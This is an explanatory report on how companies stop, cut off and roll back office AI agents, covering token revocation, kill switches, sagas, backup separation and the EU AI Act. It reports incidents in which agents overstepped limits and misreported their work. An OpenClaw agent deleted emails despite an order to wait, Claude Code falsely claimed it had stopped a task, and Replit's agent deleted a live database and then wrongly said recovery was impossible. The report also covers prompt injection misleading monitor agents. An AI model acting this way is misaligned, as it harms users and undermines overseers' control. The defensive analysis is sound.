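OpenAI warns that stopping an agent's work and revoking its authority are separate operations, and that responders need to be able to do both. Suppose an alert shows the finance manager's agent emailing parts of the forecast to an address nobody recognises. Someone in IT clicks "stop" and the agent's window closes, but the mail service may still accept requests that carry the agent's token, and a scheduled task may restart the agent in the morning.

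### Four operations

| Operation | What it does | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the task | The harness stops asking the model for the next step | A tool call already under way; scripts the agent started earlier |
| End the processes | The operating system closes the harness and the programs it started | Work on a remote server; requests from elsewhere that use the same token |
| Cancel the credentials | Services refuse the agent's further requests | Work on files that are already on the laptop |
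| Block the agent across the company | The agent can't start or sign in on devices and accounts that the company manages | Copies that are already running; tokens issued before the block |

Closing the harness doesn't cancel its token. A service normally accepts a token if its signature is valid and it hasn't expired, and closing the harness doesn't change either condition. If the harness passed the token to a connector on a server, the connector can keep using it.

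Cancelling an agent's token doesn't stop its local work. An agent recalculating a forecast on a manager's laptop needs no token to overwrite the figures, so it can continue until someone ends the process. OneDrive may also keep synchronising the wrong figures, because it uses the manager's own sign-in.

A company-wide block mainly prevents the agent from starting again. For example, blocking OpenClaw, an open-source agent, through Microsoft's Intune policies doesn't cancel the mailbox access that an employee has given it.

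Whether IT should first end the agent's process or withdraw its access depends on where the harm is happening. If the agent is sending email, IT should cancel its mail access first, because the mail service checks the token on each request. If it is deleting local files, ending the process is faster. OpenAI recommends revoking only as much authority as is needed to contain the problem, so IT might cancel the meeting session's mail access and let the forecast session finish. That is possible only if the two sessions have separate credentials.

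### A stop in order

1. **The command.** The manager clicks a button, sends a message or calls IT. The command may never arrive, or the software may not recognise it. AllThings.How notes that OpenClaw ignores commands from senders who aren't on its list of permitted people. The harness's log should show when the command arrived. A reply from the model saying that it has stopped isn't confirmation.

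2. **The harness.** The harness should request no further steps, but a tool call that has already gone out may still complete. OpenClaw has one command that ends the current session and another that stops the Gateway, the background program that runs sessions. After the second, a test connection should fail. If it succeeds, another copy is running. For an agent with a remote harness, IT has to check the provider's record of the run.

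3. **Child processes and sub-agents.** In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task whose process was still running. IT should therefore check the operating system's own list of processes, which is easier if the agent has a separate account or container. Sub-agents on other servers won't appear there, so the harness has to list and stop them separately.

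4. **Scheduled jobs.** Ending today's run leaves tomorrow's in place, and an agent that starts when a message arrives may restart within seconds. IT has to disable both the schedule and the trigger, then send a harmless test message and check that nothing starts.

5. **Queued messages.** The harness may hold further requests from the user, and the mail service may hold emails for delayed sending. There may also be an approval request on the manager's phone, and approving it an hour later could release the very action that IT wanted to stop. IT should empty each queue, expire the pending approvals and compare the result with the mail service's list of unsent messages.

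6. **Tokens held by other services.** A token obtained through an exchange can outlive the one it came from, so IT has to identify every service that issued or received one. It also has to cancel any refresh tokens. To confirm the result, IT can make a harmless read request with the agent's credentials at each service and check that the service refuses it.

The last check is to watch each service for new actions under the agent's identity until the longest-lived token expires. This check is much less useful if the agent shares the manager's identity.

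### The OpenClaw inbox case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on X how an OpenClaw agent had deleted hundreds of emails. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reproduces Yue's explanation. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses earlier text to make room for more. During compaction, the agent lost the instruction to wait.

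Yue tried to stop the agent from a phone but couldn't. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reported that the agent kept running after two differently worded orders to stop, and that Yue had to run to the Mac mini hosting it and end the processes by hand. According to PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini*, Yue's screenshots show the message "do not do that" and several variations on "stop", but not "stop" by itself, which would have aborted the run.

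The evidence comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots. AIChief's *Meta AI Researcher's Inbox Overrun by Rogue Agent* reports that the news site TechCrunch said it couldn't independently verify what happened, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that the story wasn't real. Accounts also differ on the damage. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying the agent deleted the entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails.

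OpenClaw's code makes the failed stop plausible. Before the code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the program recognised only six words as stop commands besides "/stop": "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". Each had to be the whole message. The change added phrases such as "please stop" and "stop openclaw", and made the program ignore punctuation at the end. It did not add "do not do that", and one of its tests checks that this phrase does not abort a run.

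OpenClaw's current documentation, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, includes "do not do that" but no longer lists "wait". An employee who learned the commands from one version could therefore send the wrong one in the next.

### Why a chat message is a weak stop control

By default, OpenClaw passes a message that isn't on its list to the model only after the current step finishes, and one step could delete a whole batch of emails. The message then joins a context that may already be crowded with email, and the model may follow it, misread it or continue with the original task.

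Even a recognised message may not stop everything. OpenClaw's stop command ends the current run, clears queued follow-ups and stops sub-agents, and its reply gives the number of sub-agents stopped. But the documented way to end background processes is to ask the agent to do it, so in an emergency the user has to rely on the same agent they are trying to stop.

A better control acts directly on the harness, without involving the model. It could be a button that always has the same effect, works from a phone and is also available to IT. It should use a different route from the agent's messages, so that a full queue or a frozen session can't block it. The button could also revoke the task's credentials through the identity service, which would protect the mailbox even if the process on the laptop didn't respond.

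Chat is still a convenient way to redirect an agent that is working normally. If the manager decides that Monday suits the client better than Friday, a message is enough, because the agent would do little harm by taking another step before processing it.

### How much an agent can do before it stops

The number of actions an agent completes before a stop takes effect is:

actions completed = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect)

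Suppose an agent takes 12 actions a minute. Monitoring takes three minutes to detect a problem, an analyst takes one minute to decide what to do, and the stop takes half a minute to work. The agent completes 12 × 4.5 = 54 actions in that time. It completes 36 of them before the problem is detected, and a faster stop button could prevent at most six.

The rate can rise without anyone noticing. If the agent delegates parts of the job to four sub-agents that each work at the same speed, they complete 216 actions in those 4.5 minutes. Slow logs also let actions accumulate. If a company relies on records that arrive 30 minutes late, a single agent can complete 360 actions before the company can detect the first one.

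If another process or a thief keeps using a token that still works after the stop, that use adds to the total. The table assumes that the process or thief also makes 12 requests a minute.

| Time the token works after the stop | Further actions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54 |
| 5 minutes | 60 | 114 |
| 15 minutes | 180 | 234 |
| 1 hour | 720 | 774 |
| 8 hours | 5,760 | 5,814 |

These are upper limits. Stopping the harness often stops the only program that has the token, in which case the first row applies. But responders may not know at first whether the token has been copied elsewhere, so they should plan for the longer period.

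The formula counts actions but doesn't measure how serious they are. Fifty-four calendar searches may do no harm, while the first email could disclose the whole forecast. A limit on the task can matter more than a fast response. If the mail service enforces the errand's policy and lets the meeting session send only one email, the agent can't send a second, whether IT takes five minutes or five hours to respond.

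### Short tokens and continuous access evaluation

The simplest way to shorten the last part of the window is to issue tokens that expire quickly. Microsoft's access tokens last one hour by default, according to its *Continuous access evaluation*. When a token expires, the program has to request another from Entra, which can refuse if an administrator has disabled the account. A five-minute token would limit the extra exposure to five minutes, provided IT has also stopped the harness from getting a new one.

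If tokens lasted only five minutes, the harness would need to renew them 12 times an hour for each service, and any interruption at the identity service would quickly interrupt the agent's work. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable and worse to use without eliminating the risk.

Continuous access evaluation (CAE) lets a service refuse a token before it expires. In older approaches, as Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains, the service had to ask about a token's status, or the identity service depended on programs to report that a token should no longer work. With CAE, Entra and the service send each other security events directly. For the errand, the process would look like this:

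1. The harness gets a token for the mail service from Entra.
2. An administrator revokes the sessions of the account that the agent is using, and Entra notifies the mail service.
3. The harness presents its token with the next request.
4. The mail service finds the revocation notice and refuses the request, although the token hasn't expired.
5. The harness asks Entra for a new token, and Entra requires the user to sign in again. If nobody is there to do so, the agent has no further access to the mailbox.

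Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns that the notice can take up to 15 minutes to reach a service. An agent taking 12 actions a minute could take 180 in that time, compared with 720 during the life of a one-hour token. A token that expired after five minutes would limit the worst case to 60 actions.

Because services can refuse a token in a CAE session before it expires, Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours. If the revocation notice doesn't arrive, an agent working at 12 actions a minute could take more than 20,000 actions in that time. A company should test revocation at each service its agents use instead of assuming that a setting in Entra covers them all.

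How quickly an agent loses access depends on what the administrator does. Disabling an account, resetting its password or explicitly revoking its sessions takes effect promptly. Removing the account from a group or changing an access policy can take up to a day, although Microsoft has reduced the delay to two hours in some cases. An administrator who removes the agent from the group with access to the forecast may therefore think it has lost access while it is still reading the file. Microsoft's remedy is to revoke the user's sessions as well.

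CAE also has gaps in coverage. It began with Exchange, SharePoint and Teams, its support varies by application, and it doesn't work for guest accounts. Someone who loses access while editing a document with others may be able to keep editing until the document closes. The program requesting access must support CAE too, so a harness that doesn't will get an ordinary one-hour token.

Most of Microsoft's documentation covers people's accounts. For applications with their own identity, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes a command that marks the application as compromised and revokes its access through CAE. The command works promptly only if the token has an "xms_cc" field showing that it supports CAE. Otherwise, access can last until the token expires, typically after 60 to 90 minutes. A separate policy can then prevent anyone from signing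 in to the application again.

### How many companies can cut an agent off

In a November 2026 survey of 214 security leaders, two out of three companies couldn't cut off an agent's access in a single step (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent governance has an off switch problem*). The survey platform Gather conducted the survey, and the identity company NewCore sponsored it.

The other answers help explain why. At most of the companies, agents could sign in with the credentials of the person they worked for, and most companies used at least three sign-in methods. IT might therefore have to find and disable a different identity for the same agent in each system. Only a third of the companies limited an agent's permissions to its current task.

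Companies that had named an owner for every agent were almost three times as likely to have a one-step off switch. The survey can't show whether naming owners led to better controls or whether well-organised companies did both. The chief executive of NewCore, which has an interest in selling identity controls, recommends recording each agent's owner in its identity and issuing no credentials to an agent without an owner.

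The survey relied on what leaders reported, and their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Among respondents who were confident that they could list every agent at their company, six in ten had found an unapproved or unknown agent in the past year. Some of the companies that reported a one-step switch may likewise discover that it ends a session but leaves tokens valid.

In *The AI agent kill switch problem*, Livingston (2026) reported in December that 41% of organisations said an AI agent had led to a security incident. Because this is a share of organisations, it doesn't give the chance that any one agent will cause an incident. It also doesn't show how many of the incidents a faster stop would have prevented.

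A drill gives a company better evidence about its own controls. OpenAI recommends practising before giving agents broad autonomy, including exercises with a compromised tool and an attempt to transfer sensitive data. For the finance manager's agent, IT could start a harmless task that adds a numbered line to a test file and sends a numbered message to a test mailbox every five seconds. After IT stops the agent, the last number in each shows how long the agent kept that access. Repeating the drill at night would test whether the person on call has the permissions to stop the agent.

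### Automatic restriction of risky agents

Automation can speed up detection and decision-making. In October, Abdo's *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (2026) announced controls in Microsoft 365 E7 and Project Perception, Microsoft's automated security system, that adapt an agent's access as its risk changes. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your Frontier Transformation* (2026) had described the underlying signals in March: Defender assesses whether an agent has been compromised, Entra assesses its identity risk, and Purview contributes signals about risky use of data.

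EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) describes how the system would use these signals. "Dynamic Agent Risk" continually assesses what the agent is doing, and "Dynamic Conditional Access" narrows its permissions during the task. The response can increase in stages:

| Response | Effect on the errand | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Remove permission to make changes | The agent can read the forecast but not edit it | The manager finishes the edits |
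| Require approval | The next consequential action waits for a person | The task stalls if the manager is out |
| Isolate or stop the agent | The agent loses its connections or ends its work | The manager has to find out which steps are complete |

Removing an agent's permission to make changes is a useful first response when it is damaging a workbook, but may do little about a leak, because the agent can still read confidential files. A company should check whether "changes" includes sending email and sharing links, and block those separately if it doesn't.

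Microsoft also plans to use AI agents to supervise other agents. *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that these "Guardian Agents" would monitor actions and intervene as the risk rises, alongside human review. They could respond much faster than an analyst with a queue of alerts. But planted text may mislead them too, so fixed limits still need to apply when a Guardian Agent approves an action.

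Microsoft's announcement described capabilities but gave no rates for missed attacks or false alarms. OpenAI would restrict automated responses to clearly limited containment actions that the company has approved in advance, and would leave people to judge serious or ambiguous incidents. For example, a system could automatically suspend one task's mail access, but a person would have to decide whether to block the agent for the whole finance department.

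### The cost of false stops

The earlier detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions raises about 111 false alarms for every real one. If each false stop takes up 20 minutes of the manager's time, at $60 an hour, the company loses about $2,200 for each harmful action it interrupts. That may be worthwhile if the action would have leaked the forecast, but not if it would have moved an internal meeting. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the cost falls to about $22.

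Restoring access can take longer than removing it. Microsoft says that after an administrator disables and re-enables an account, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise it again, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. If the agent uses the manager's account, a false alarm could leave the manager without email for more than half an hour. Cancelling only the credentials for one task avoids this.

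Stopping an agent can also leave work half-finished. If the agent is stopped after moving the client review but before sending the email, the client may get an updated invitation with no explanation. If it is stopped while editing the forecast, some sheets may contain this month's figures and others last month's, with totals that look plausible but are wrong. The manager may not realise that the work is incomplete.

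For an ordinary error, the harness can reduce this problem by pausing at a safe point, such as after it has saved the whole workbook. It should then list the completed and outstanding steps and check them against the receiving services' records. If the agent may be leaking data, IT shouldn't wait for a safe point, because an incomplete workbook is easier to repair than a disclosure.

Attackers could also exploit automatic stops. If an agent is shut down whenever it reads an email that looks like a prompt injection, an outsider could interrupt a finance department's work by sending such emails repeatedly. Quarantining the suspicious email and suspending only the task in which the agent read it would limit the disruption.

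Before enforcing a policy that blocks risky agents, companies can estimate how much legitimate work it would interrupt. HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* relays Microsoft's advice to run such policies first in report-only mode, which records what would have been blocked without blocking it. IT can then ask the affected employees which of the recorded blocks would have interrupted legitimate work.

Before restarting an agent, IT should find out what triggered the stop. If the cause was a planted instruction, resuming the old session may reload it, so a fresh session with new credentials is safer. OpenAI advises companies to write down in advance what has to happen before an agent resumes work, so that the decision doesn't depend on how urgently someone wants the task finished.

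## Reversing what an agent has done

Stopping the finance manager's agent prevents further harm but leaves the moved meeting, the edited forecast and the email to the client as they are. The audit trail shows which items the agent changed. Someone then has to work out which changes the company can undo.

### Three classes of action

A company can undo some of an agent's actions exactly, restoring the file or record to its earlier state. For others, it can only take a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the first, such as sending a correction. There are also some actions it can't undo or offset.

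| Action | Usual class | Best available remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file | Restorable | Return to an earlier version | Decisions people made from the wrong figures |
| Deleting a file | Restorable for a limited time | Take it out of the recycle bin | Nothing, if someone notices in time |
| Moving or cancelling a meeting | Compensable | Move it back and explain | The notices people received |
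| Sending an internal message | Compensable | Recall it or send a correction | Whatever colleagues have read |
| Sending an external email | Compensable or irreversible, depending on the content | Send a correction | The first email, in the client's mailbox |
| Making a payment | Compensable at best | Ask for a refund | Fees, or the whole sum if the recipient refuses |
| Disclosing data | Irreversible | Ask the recipient to delete it | Copies, and what the recipient now knows |

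Calendar changes are harder to reverse than they look. If an agent cancels a client meeting, a manager can put it back at the same time, but the client has already received the cancellation and may have given the hour to someone else.

Actions of the same kind can also belong in different classes. Sending a correction largely repairs an email that gives the wrong time, but does nothing about one with the whole forecast attached. For payments, *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) contrasts a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract, which leave very different losses after all attempts at recovery.

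A disclosure can be undone only if nobody has seen the information. If the agent shared a link to the forecast and the log shows that nobody opened it, removing the link solves the problem. Removing it doesn't help once someone has read the file because, as Wei and Xiong point out, revoking access can't recall information already released.

### What office software can put back

Most offices already have version history, which keeps earlier copies of a file, and recycle bins, which keep deleted items for a set period. The table gives the standard limits in 2025. Administrators can change several of these limits, so a company should check its own settings.

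| Feature | Microsoft 365 | Google Workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions of a file | Up to 500 by default in SharePoint and OneDrive | Version history for Google's own formats; for other files, 30 days or 100 versions |
| Deleted files | 93 days | 30 days in the bin, then 25 more in which an administrator can restore them |
| Deleted email | 14 days by default after it leaves the Deleted Items folder, extendable to 30 | 30 days in the bin, then 25 more for an administrator |
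| Delay before sending | Up to 10 seconds in the new Outlook; up to two hours with a rule in classic Outlook | 5 to 30 seconds in Gmail |
| Recall after delivery | Only within the same organisation | None |

These features work best on a single file that someone checks soon. SharePoint and OneDrive can also restore a whole library to an earlier point in the past 30 days. This helps if an agent has damaged hundreds of files, but it also undoes everything colleagues have done in that library since then. Files in a laptop folder that doesn't synchronise with a cloud service have none of this protection.

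Delayed sending helps a person who spots a typing error just after clicking "send", but a thirty-second delay is too short for a manager who is away for two hours. The delay may also be a feature of the mail application, in which case it doesn't apply to email that the agent sends through a connector. The company can get a longer and more reliable delay by having the harness hold outgoing mail.

Recalling an email removes it from colleagues' mailboxes, in some cases even after they have read it. Recall doesn't remove copies from a client's mail server, and it can't undo the disclosure if a colleague has already read confidential information, such as a salary figure.

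Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced two recovery features for whole Windows PCs. Point-in-time restore, with a preview to follow, returns one PC or a group of PCs to an earlier state. Cloud rebuild, announced as a preview, reinstalls Windows. These features are useful if an agent has broken the PC's settings. They are a poor way to recover one workbook, because returning the whole PC to Tuesday morning can also remove what the manager did on Tuesday afternoon. Neither changes anything in the client's mailbox or the company's online calendar.

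### Working on a copy

Keeping changes separate until someone has checked them is often easier than repairing the original. The agent can edit a copy of the forecast, and the manager can replace the original after looking at the differences.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a whole task. The software directs the agent's file changes to a shadow copy, which the agent sees as the real folder, and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. At the end of the task, it checks the changes and messages together, then releases or discards them. In tests on 45 risky workflows, including office and customer support tasks, an agent without such controls completed the harmful action every time. Controls modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of the 45, and Cordon stopped all of them. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of failure that Cordon checks for, so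 it may not stop every harmful action in a company's own tasks.

How much Cordon slowed tasks depended mostly on approvals. The average task took 31 seconds instead of 26 when the reviewer approved every risky action. When the reviewer rejected them, tasks finished slightly faster than without Cordon because those with risky actions ended early.

Discarding the copy took about 4 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues compared this with two ways of restoring files in Git, the version-control system that programmers use. Both left a median of 73 differences, mainly files that the agent had created and Git wasn't tracking. A more thorough Git clean-up removed those files but still failed in 3 of 15 trials because it didn't restore a changed file permission. Similarly, on an office desktop, restoring the forecast workbook doesn't delete the copy that the agent exported to Downloads.

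A snapshot records a system's state at one moment, and it needs to include running programs as well as files. If IT restores the workbook on disk while Excel still has the agent's version open, the next save can write the wrong figures back. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) captures files and running programs together for coding agents. It saved a snapshot in 11 milliseconds and restored it in 2, while two existing sandboxes took 425 and 644 milliseconds to restore. An office agent hardly needs that speed. Its bigger problem is that a snapshot of the laptop doesn't include the company's mail and calendar services.

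### Sagas: undoing steps in reverse order

In a database, a transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The finance manager's errand involves a calendar, a file store and a mail service, which don't share transactions. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way round this kind of problem in 1987, which they called a saga. Each step T has a compensating action C. If the third step fails, the system runs:

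T1, T2, C2, C1

The system undoes an agent's steps starting with the last, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Before each step is taken, the system has to record what the compensating action will need, since the old values may be gone afterwards.

| Step | What the harness records first | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Move the review to Friday 10:00 | The old time, Thursday 14:00 | Move it back and explain |
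| 2. Update two cells in the forecast | The old values and the file's version number | Put the old values back |
| 3. Email the client | The recipient and the text | Send a correction |

Suppose the mail service rejects the email because the address no longer exists. Nothing went out, so step 3 needs no correction, and the harness turns to the forecast. But a colleague has edited the workbook in the meantime. Restoring the version from before the errand would delete the colleague's work along with the agent's. The harness has to compare three versions, cell by cell:

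| Cell | Before the agent | After the agent | Now | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March sales | 410 | 450 | 450 | Restore 410 |
| March costs | 380 | 395 | 402 | Ask the colleague, who has changed the agent's figure |
| April sales | 430 | 430 | 445 | Leave it, because only the colleague changed it |

Even this can go wrong, because the colleague may have raised April's sales to 445 on the basis that March's appeared to be 450. The colleague needs to know about the reversal even when the two edits are in different cells. The harness should also check that nobody has saved another version since the comparison. *ACRFence*, a study of agent recovery, lists reports that the undo feature in the coding tool Cursor reversed the work of unrelated agents.

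Next, the harness moves the review back to Thursday. The client receives a second notice within minutes of the first. If another meeting has taken the Thursday slot, the compensating action fails too, and a person has to find a new time.

Much of this unwinding was unnecessary, because the forecast was correct and had nothing to do with the client's address. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) recommends grouping only the smallest set of actions that have to succeed or fail together. Here that means grouping the calendar change with the email and leaving the forecast separate, so that a failed email doesn't put anyone's spreadsheet edits at risk. Often the best response is to fix the problem and continue, in this case by finding the client's new address and having the manager confirm it.

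Compensating actions also need permission to run. If IT has revoked the agent's access, the agent can't move back a meeting it rescheduled, and restoring access would defeat the purpose of stopping it. A separate recovery service could have permission only to reverse recorded changes.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates much of the work of reversing an agent's actions. The software takes snapshots of local files and programs and records a compensating action for each supported change to an online service. For a database, it saves the old values as part of the same operation that overwrites them. A rollback restores the snapshot and runs the recorded actions. Across system and database administration tasks, the software added 1% to 3% to completion time. Someone must write a suitable undo for each service, and some actions have no such undo.

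After a rollback, the agent also needs accurate information about the current state. Its conversation history may still include moving the meeting to Friday, and the agent could plan its next step as if that change were still in place. Planarian adds a description of the restored state and the outcomes of earlier attempts, so that the agent doesn't repeat the same mistake.

### When trying again repeats the action

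If the connection drops after the mail service accepts the email but before the service confirms this, the harness treats the send as failed, even though the client has the message. If the harness tries again, the client gets the message twice.

According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt didn't happen, if repeating the action has no further effect, or if the receiving service removes duplicates. For example, setting a review to Friday 10:00 twice does no harm, but retrying an invoice payment could pay the invoice twice.

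Services often detect duplicate requests by a reference number sent with each request. This works for conventional software, which sends the same number again after a crash. *ACRFence* (2026) describes how it can fail with an agent. The agent pays someone and then crashes, and the harness restores it to a point before the payment. The model then generates the request again with a different reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment. A dishonest payee whose service the agent uses could cause the crash deliberately. None of the 12 agent frameworks surveyed in the paper ensured that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

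The harness should therefore generate the reference number itself and store it, with the result of the payment, in a log that the restore doesn't rewind. Permissions should also stay outside the restored state, because returning to Monday's snapshot could otherwise bring back access that IT withdrew on Tuesday.

### Holding back what nobody can undo

If an action has no good remedy, the harness can delay it until the rest of the task has succeeded, in addition to any approval by a person. Atomix sorts actions by whether the software can undo them and whether it can delay them. In one example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then confirms by email. The bookings happen immediately because the agent can cancel them, in some cases for a fee, but Atomix holds the email until the bookings have succeeded. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings in reverse order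 and discards the email.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with tasks that broke off partway through, after which the confirmation email should never have gone out.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent in 500 trials |
|---|---|
| No recovery method | 500 |
| Saga, with compensating actions | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and try again | 200 |
| Atomix, which holds the email | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

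Two other methods that hold the email also sent none, so the delay matters more than the system. Holding didn't block legitimate mail, since every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. The last row shows how much depends on someone labeling each tool correctly, and a new version of a connector can make an old label wrong.

A second test measured whether agents could complete customer service tasks cleanly when each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix succeeded in 17 of 30 tasks and checkpoints in 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most other methods succeeded in 7% of tasks or fewer. A 30% fault rate is far higher than an office should expect, but even the best method left 13 of the 30 tasks unfinished or in need of repair.

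Holding actions doesn't solve every problem. If a task ends with an email and a payment, the harness has to release one first. If it releases the email first and the payment then fails, the email announcing the payment has already gone out.

Many individually acceptable actions can also add up to a loss the company can't absorb. Mohammadi simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company willing to risk $250,000 a day. The simulation counts only the part of each order that the company can't recover:

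loss that remains = value × (1 − share recovered)

On average, the company recovered 75% of an order's value, so a $15,000 order left $3,750 at risk. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the total reached 2.4 times the company's limit on average. A shared budget, which deducted a cautious 52% of each order's value before the purchase, kept the total within the limit in all 300 runs. It also blocked 86% of the purchases prompted by the alert, some of which the company might have wanted. Halting the agents after losses reached the limit worked less well. When information was delayed, the total reached 2.2 times the limit because the orders had gone out before the halt.

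### Why the agent shouldn't control undo

Desktop agents still recover poorly from their own mistakes. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took agents that operate the screen on Linux and Windows and led each one off course partway through a task it could complete. They checked whether the agent had returned to the earlier state by replaying the remaining steps and seeing whether the task still came out right. Without help, agents seldom tried to go back and seldom succeeded. Success rose more than tenfold when a separate recovery step gave the model the exact state to restore, but a poor recovery could leave the task worse off.

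The replay was necessary because a screen can look right when something behind it has changed. An agent might restore the visible figures in a workbook but leave a hidden setting altered, so its report that it has put everything back needs to be checked against the file.

Product undo features can also cover less than users assume. According to Li and colleagues, Claude Code's documentation says its checkpoints don't undo changes made by shell commands or most edits by sub-agents. Rewinding a session may therefore restore the earlier conversation but leave some files as the agent changed them.

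An agent acting on a planted instruction is a greater danger because, if it controls undo, it could reverse a correction or delete the earlier versions that would show what it changed. Letting an agent ask for a rollback is still useful when it reaches a dead end. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent's rollback tool accepts only a reason and can't change anything itself. The software around the agent carries out the restore. An office could also require a person's approval whenever the restore would affect colleagues' work.

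### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

The agent then reported that a rollback couldn't recover the data. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. Believing the agent might have led Lemkin to rebuild the records by hand.

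Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and pointed to the company's backups and one-click restore. Replit also began work on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Most of what is known comes from posts by Lemkin and Masad, which don't give a full account of how long the recovery took.

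This was a coding agent with access to a live database, which few office agents have. But the finance manager's agent could do something similar on a smaller scale, such as overwriting a shared workbook and then wrongly stating that no earlier version exists. Anyone handling such an incident should check the version history before accepting that answer.

### Separate permissions for backups

Lemkin's data survived because there was still a usable copy. In an office, the agent may be able to delete the copies too. Someone who can edit files in a SharePoint library can normally delete earlier versions of those files and remove items from the recycle bin, and an agent with the manager's rights can do the same. Version history then protects against a mistaken edit, but not against an agent that also deletes old versions to save space.

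A company needs at least one set of backups that neither the agent's account nor the manager's can change or delete. The backup service can be allowed to read files and add new copies, while a separate account that no agent can use restores them. Retention rules should stop even the backup service from deleting a copy early. Restoring also needs its own check, because replacing a new file with an old one destroys the newer work.

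Backups have to go back further than an error is likely to go unnoticed. If an agent introduces an error into the forecast in January and nobody notices until the end of the quarter, 30 days of backups will contain only copies with the error. IT can test recovery by letting an agent damage a sample folder while a colleague edits one of its files, then timing the recovery of both the original figures and the colleague's changes.

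## Legal duties, ownership and staged deployment

The finance manager's errand probably falls outside the strictest part of the EU's AI Act. The same agent could fall within it if the manager later asks it to rank the finance team by how quickly they answer email. The Act classifies AI systems mainly by their intended purpose, so a company can't tell from the product's name whether the strictest rules apply.

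### When an office agent is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone AI system "high-risk", a status that creates duties for its supplier and the company using it. For most offices, the relevant entries concern employment: choosing job applicants, deciding on pay, promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, and monitoring or evaluating staff. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include examples close to what desktop agents do.

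| Task | Class in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting flights and hotels for a business trip | Not high-risk | It doesn't affect anyone's employment |
| Warning an employee, and nobody else, about a wrong recipient | Not high-risk | It helps the employee without reporting on them |
| Scheduling job interviews | Exempt | It is a narrow procedural task |
| Improving the wording of a finished promotion report | Exempt | A manager has already made the assessment |
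| Allocating work partly by how quickly people answer email | High-risk | It judges individual behaviour |
| Rating employees' output | High-risk | It evaluates performance |

An agent that ranks CVs is high-risk even if a recruiter confirms every ranking. If one agent extracts details from CVs, another scores them and a third books the interviews, the Commission would assess them together, and the booking step could lose its exemption. A system that profiles people, for example by predicting their reliability from personal data, can't use the exemptions.

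General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission would treat a product as high-risk if its supplier presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the supplier's advertising promoted them. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, argues instead that the user of a tool such as Copilot defines its intended purpose. The Commission's reading is closer to the Act, which defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission promised a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

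A product could therefore count as high-risk because of its marketing, even at a company that uses it only for calendars. The Commission has left the details of users' duties to separate guidelines. Meanwhile, a company can ask its supplier to state in writing which employment uses the product allows. It also needs to control how staff configure the agent, because a company that turns a general office agent into a CV-ranking tool may take on the supplier's legal duties as well as its own.

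### Duties and dates

The high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. By October, only one of the supporting standards, on quality management, had appeared.

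The table draws on the European Commission's *Article 26* and, for Articles 12 and 14, on *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026), a study of agents in regulated finance.

| Article | Who acts | Duty for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Supplier | Build in automatic event logs that cover the system's whole life |
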